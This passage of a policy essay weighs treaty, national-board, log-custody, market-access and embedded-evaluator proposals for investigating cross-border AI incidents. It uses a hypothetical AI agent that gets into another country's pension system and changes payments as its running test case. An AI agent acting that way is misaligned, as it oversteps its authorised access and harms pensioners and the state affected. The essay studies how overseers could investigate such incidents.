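*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization modelled partly on ICAO. It would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each government regulates its AI developers to an agreed standard. It would not investigate accidents, but the same treaty could create a body that did. Fiebig's plan to give each incident to the smallest body that covers everyone involved would send many cases to regional organisations. Aviation already has some of these, such as the accident investigation agency shared by seven West African states.

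Other proposals start with national boards. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board to investigate failures of automated systems, much as the NTSB investigates crashes. But a government can also weaken a board like this. In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board while they were examining the hacking of American telephone companies.

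If national boards recognised one another, each would accept the others' evidence without repeating the work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes a related case for controls on AI systems in use. States can agree to set up shared certification authorities and mutual recognition, which no country can build alone.

An AI agreement could adopt Annex 13's system of accredited representatives, but it would have to give most affected states more rights. Under the existing rules, they would have only the few rights of a state whose citizens died in a crash, and they would need the fuller rights of the states of design and manufacture. If one faulty update harmed people in forty countries, the investigators could hardly admit forty delegations, so groups of states would probably have to share a representative.

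An automatic preservation order would suspend deletion as soon as a company recorded an incident or received a credible warning of one. With the Budapest Convention's preservation requests, a foreign government has to ask first. The order would have to cover the developer, the deployer and the cloud company, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list custody of evidence across organisations among the gaps in current research. It would also need a minimum retention period, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare incident, and a log kept for only 30 days could have been deleted before any order took effect.

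Storing copies of logs with a third party would protect them earlier. Lennart Heim and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, argue that cloud companies could keep records for regulators because they already run the machines. But some of the largest cloud companies have invested in the developers whose records they would hold, and many are in the same country as those developers.

A neutral custodian abroad would avoid both problems. Each day the developer could encrypt its log, deposit a copy with the custodian and split the key into three parts, any two of which would open the file. The developer's home state would hold one part, the custodian another and a panel of other governments the third. No holder could read the log alone, and the home state could not keep the other two from opening it. The main drawback would be less privacy for users. Ansari notes that monitoring individual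 requests to a model affects users far more directly than monitoring its training does. It would be easier to begin with the logs of internal tests, which contain less customer data.

Finally, the OECD's common reporting format gives investigators no power over the evidence, but the other proposals would work better with it.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, and will use it to seek the agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

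- People keep control of AI, and can spot and stop a system that misbehaves.
- Developers disclose the risks they know of to governments and the public.
- Independent experts verify how well developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public in fields such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Under the second guardrail, which covers incidents, developers are asked to be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". The announcement does not define an incident, set a deadline or specify which government should receive the report, so a developer could arguably comply by telling only its own government. Burnham went slightly further on the third guardrail when he told MPs that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He did not propose giving an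 affected state any right to investigate.

AISI may soon provide some of the detail. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told parliament on 3 December that it would publish new technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026).

The G20 is a sensible place to start because its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. However, its declarations do not bind anyone. In September, President Trump told a United Nations meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the same meeting, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

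Britain has also chosen to seek this agreement before passing a dedicated AI law of its own (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In September the chair of the science committee had already asked ministers what reporting requirements covered incidents like the Hugging Face hack and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Until Britain legislates, it may be asking other countries to accept a duty that it has not clearly imposed on its own developers.

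### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have already gained some access without a treaty. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators whose role would include reporting incidents. The next month Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools.

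*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove some of the evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes this as a right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The terms of METR's first major assessment under the arrangement were broader, letting Anthropic redact any non-public information.

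That assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

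A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full version, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. She wrote that the material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that Anthropic's reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in private (Byrne, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026).

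OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Critics doubt that evaluators can restrain a company that lets them in by choice. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

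The point about revocable access is hard to dispute. According to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. But METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

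An accident investigation might also involve fewer redactions, since one agent's log probably reveals less about a company's research than the data METR was examining. But the evaluators don't have to tell an affected government what they know, even if it asks.

### Testing the proposals on three cases

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent that gets into another country's pension system and changes some payments. In one version of this incident, the company refuses to hand over its records, but its home state wants to help. In a second, the home state blocks the inquiry on national security grounds. In a third, the affected state wants to hide that its pension agency had ignored warnings about its security.

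The table lists which of the five powers over evidence (notification, preservation, access, analysis and publication) outsiders could count on. All but the last two rows assume that both states have joined a treaty containing the proposal and have written it into their own law.

| Proposal | Reluctant company | Home state invokes national security | Affected state hides its failings |
|---|---|---|---|
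| International or regional body | Preservation, access, analysis, publication | Publication of what it learns elsewhere | Access to the company's log, analysis, publication |
| National boards that recognise one another | Preservation, access, analysis, publication, all through the home state's board | None | The home state's board can analyse the company's log and publish |
| Accredited representatives | Access and a share in the analysis | None | Access and a share in the analysis, for the home state |
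| Automatic preservation order | Preservation | Preservation, but no outsider can check it | Preservation of the company's log |
| Copies of logs with a custodian abroad | Preservation and access | Preservation and access, for logs already deposited | Preservation and access, for the company's log |
| Common incident format | None by itself | None | None |
| Manchester Compact, as announced | Notification, if the home state makes it law | None | Notification of the public, if reports are public |
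| Embedded evaluators | Access and analysis while the company allows it; limited publication | None guaranteed | Access to the company's log and analysis; limited publication |

#### A reluctant company

The company offers the pension agency only a two-page summary. Under a treaty, the affected state's board would ask the home state's board for the log, and the home board would order the company to produce it. The company could ask a judge to protect its trade secrets, but it could no longer argue that a foreign government had no authority over it. The boards could act without anyone suspecting a crime, which would remove one of the main obstacles safety investigators face today.

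The home board might lose interest once the company had fixed the fault. An accredited representative from the affected state would have reason to keep asking what else the agent had changed. But if the treaty copied Annex 13's confidentiality rules, the representative would need the home board's consent to publish any answers.

Notification is harder to secure, because the home board would also need the power to make the company search its old records. OpenAI and Anthropic searched theirs voluntarily in 2026. Embedded evaluators might find the incident first, but a company that wanted to hide it could limit what they saw or end the arrangement.

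#### A home state that invokes national security

Now the home state says that its armed forces use the same model and that the log would reveal the model's weaknesses. The national board must obey its government, so the accredited representative loses access. The company may still preserve the log, but nobody outside the country can confirm that.

A treaty could make this refusal more awkward by requiring the home state to list in writing the records it was withholding. It could also require the state to let a neutral inspector with a security clearance read them, much like the "managed access" that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and confirm whether they concerned military systems. If the home state refused this too, the treaty body could publish the refusal, but it still would not have the log. Even in aviation, Amendment 20 allows a state with a conflict of interest to keep control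 of the investigation.

Holding a copy of the evidence abroad is the only proposal that would secure much of it if a state refused to cooperate, because the state would have agreed to share it before the incident. That early commitment also makes the proposal the hardest to negotiate. A government that regards its AI companies as strategic would see that it could lose control of their logs, and would probably exclude sensitive projects or refuse to sign. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial operation, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the system itself.

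The affected state would then have to work from its own server logs, public traces and any intelligence it had, as Canada did after Iran shot down flight 752.

#### An affected state that hides its failings

In the third case, the company's records are the check on the government. They may show that the agent entered through a page with no password, or that the pension agency took weeks to answer a warning. If the treaty let the developer's home state append comments to the report, as aviation rules let the state of design do, that state could object when the pension agency blamed the AI for the agency's own mistakes.

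The home state isn't neutral either, since it may prefer to blame the victim's poor security. A board independent of both governments would be more convincing. Without one, the public is better off with two biased accounts than with one, provided each side has had to show the other its evidence.

Mutual recognition could spread a misleading account to other countries if the affected state's board answers to the ministry that runs the pension agency. The treaty would therefore need to make boards pass an independence test before other states recognise their findings, and it should not let the affected state veto the release of a log held by a custodian.

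Britain has the same problem. Burnham suspected that AI tools were involved in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and asked the department itself to carry out an expert-led review. The government's new cyber security bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but ministers have so far promised only to review whether it should cover government services.

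### The case for the aviation model

Governments have kept the aviation system going through wars and diplomatic crises, which is the best reason to copy it. ICAO has 193 member states, including countries that agree on little else. China let American investigators examine the wreckage and recorders of flight 5735, and Iran sent flight 752's recorders to France. Joining the system did not make either government fully open, but the public would know less about both crashes if China and Iran had never joined.

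States cooperate on aviation safety mainly because they all depend on safe flights, wherever the aircraft were built. Many countries will have a similar interest in AI, since a model that damages hospital records in one country may also be running in another country's hospitals. Burnham says even some people in the leading AI companies have told him that governments need to step in because progress is accelerating without guardrails.

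Separating safety investigations from blame would also help. Engineers would speak more freely, and a government could more easily admit foreign experts if their report did not determine who pays.

An AI agreement also would not have to begin with everything Annex 13 now contains, since governments added the rights of participation over several decades. Governments could begin with duties to warn the affected state and preserve the log, which require the least trust, and negotiate access later. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) says the field has not systematically applied lessons from other sectors, and these two duties would be an easy place to start.

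### The case against it

Countries cooperate on air accident investigations partly because a country that runs an investigation this year may need access to another country's wreckage next year, which gives it a reason to treat foreign investigators well. But the leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China. Those two governments would usually be the ones asked to open their companies' records, and most other countries would have little to offer them in return.

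The two governments also see each other as rivals. Hits Radio reports that the White House is wary of any measure that might let Asian competitors gain on American firms. Investigating a crashed airliner can reveal trade secrets, but it rarely helps anyone build a better aircraft. The records of an advanced model might help a rival build a better model, which is why Anthropic removed so much from METR's assessment. Each government would also suspect the other's accredited representatives of being intelligence agents.

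Governments also have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident. Annex 13 clearly defines an accident, covering death or serious injury, major damage to the aircraft, and an aircraft that is missing or completely inaccessible. The Future Society lists inconsistent and unclear definitions of "AI incidents" among its main findings. For example, countries may disagree about whether an agent that reads a file left open by a badly built website is attacking the site or browsing it.

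Aviation regulators can also withhold permission to fly. An airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness to fly abroad, and an airline needs a licence. Most AI models need no comparable approval before people in another country can use them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy.

Of these objections, the problem of definition is the easiest to solve, because governments could start with a narrow list, such as deaths and unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers. Secrecy is a good reason to limit who reads the records, but outsiders can work with confidential material, as the evaluators at Anthropic have done. The imbalance between the few countries that build advanced AI and the many that use it is much harder to fix, because better drafting cannot give the United States or China a reason to accept an inspection they do not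 need.

### Is market access a better lever?

That imbalance is the main argument for relying on market access instead. A country that imports AI may have no records to exchange, but it can set conditions for selling to its customers. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act are based on access to the EU market, so the Commission doesn't need permission from the developer's home state.

The United States has used the same kind of pressure in aviation. Since the 1990s its aviation regulator has checked whether other governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. If a government fails, its airlines cannot start new routes to the United States. The programme covers licensing, operations and airworthiness, but not accident investigation, so it does not penalise a country for never finishing its accident reports.

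Market access works best when a company is reluctant to share its records, because a state with a large market can obtain them even if the home state does nothing. It works less well when the home state invokes national security. The company might then be fined abroad for withholding the log and prosecuted at home for releasing it, and it would probably fear its own government more. Market access doesn't help when the affected state is hiding its own failings, because that state controls access to the market.

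Small states would be at the greatest disadvantage. If Fiji threatened to block a leading model unless the developer handed over a log, the company could leave, and Fijian businesses would lose the service. The EU could make the same demand and get the log, but it would have no duty to share it with Fiji. Small states would depend on governments with large markets to ask the right questions, and those governments might drop an inquiry in exchange for investment or a trade deal.

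Small states could pool their markets, for example by all agreeing to bar any developer that withholds evidence from one of them. That would be a lot to ask, because every member would have to give up a useful service over an incident in another country.

Trager and colleagues propose that countries ban imports of goods that rely on AI from any jurisdiction the international body has not certified. If governments made cooperation with foreign investigations a condition of certification, a home state that refused Fiji's request could lose access to the European market as well as Fiji's. But the condition would work only if the largest importers enforced it on behalf of the smallest, including against the United States or China. Certification could also hurt the countries it was meant to help, since a poor country with a few AI companies might lack the staff to meet the standard and have its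 own exports banned.
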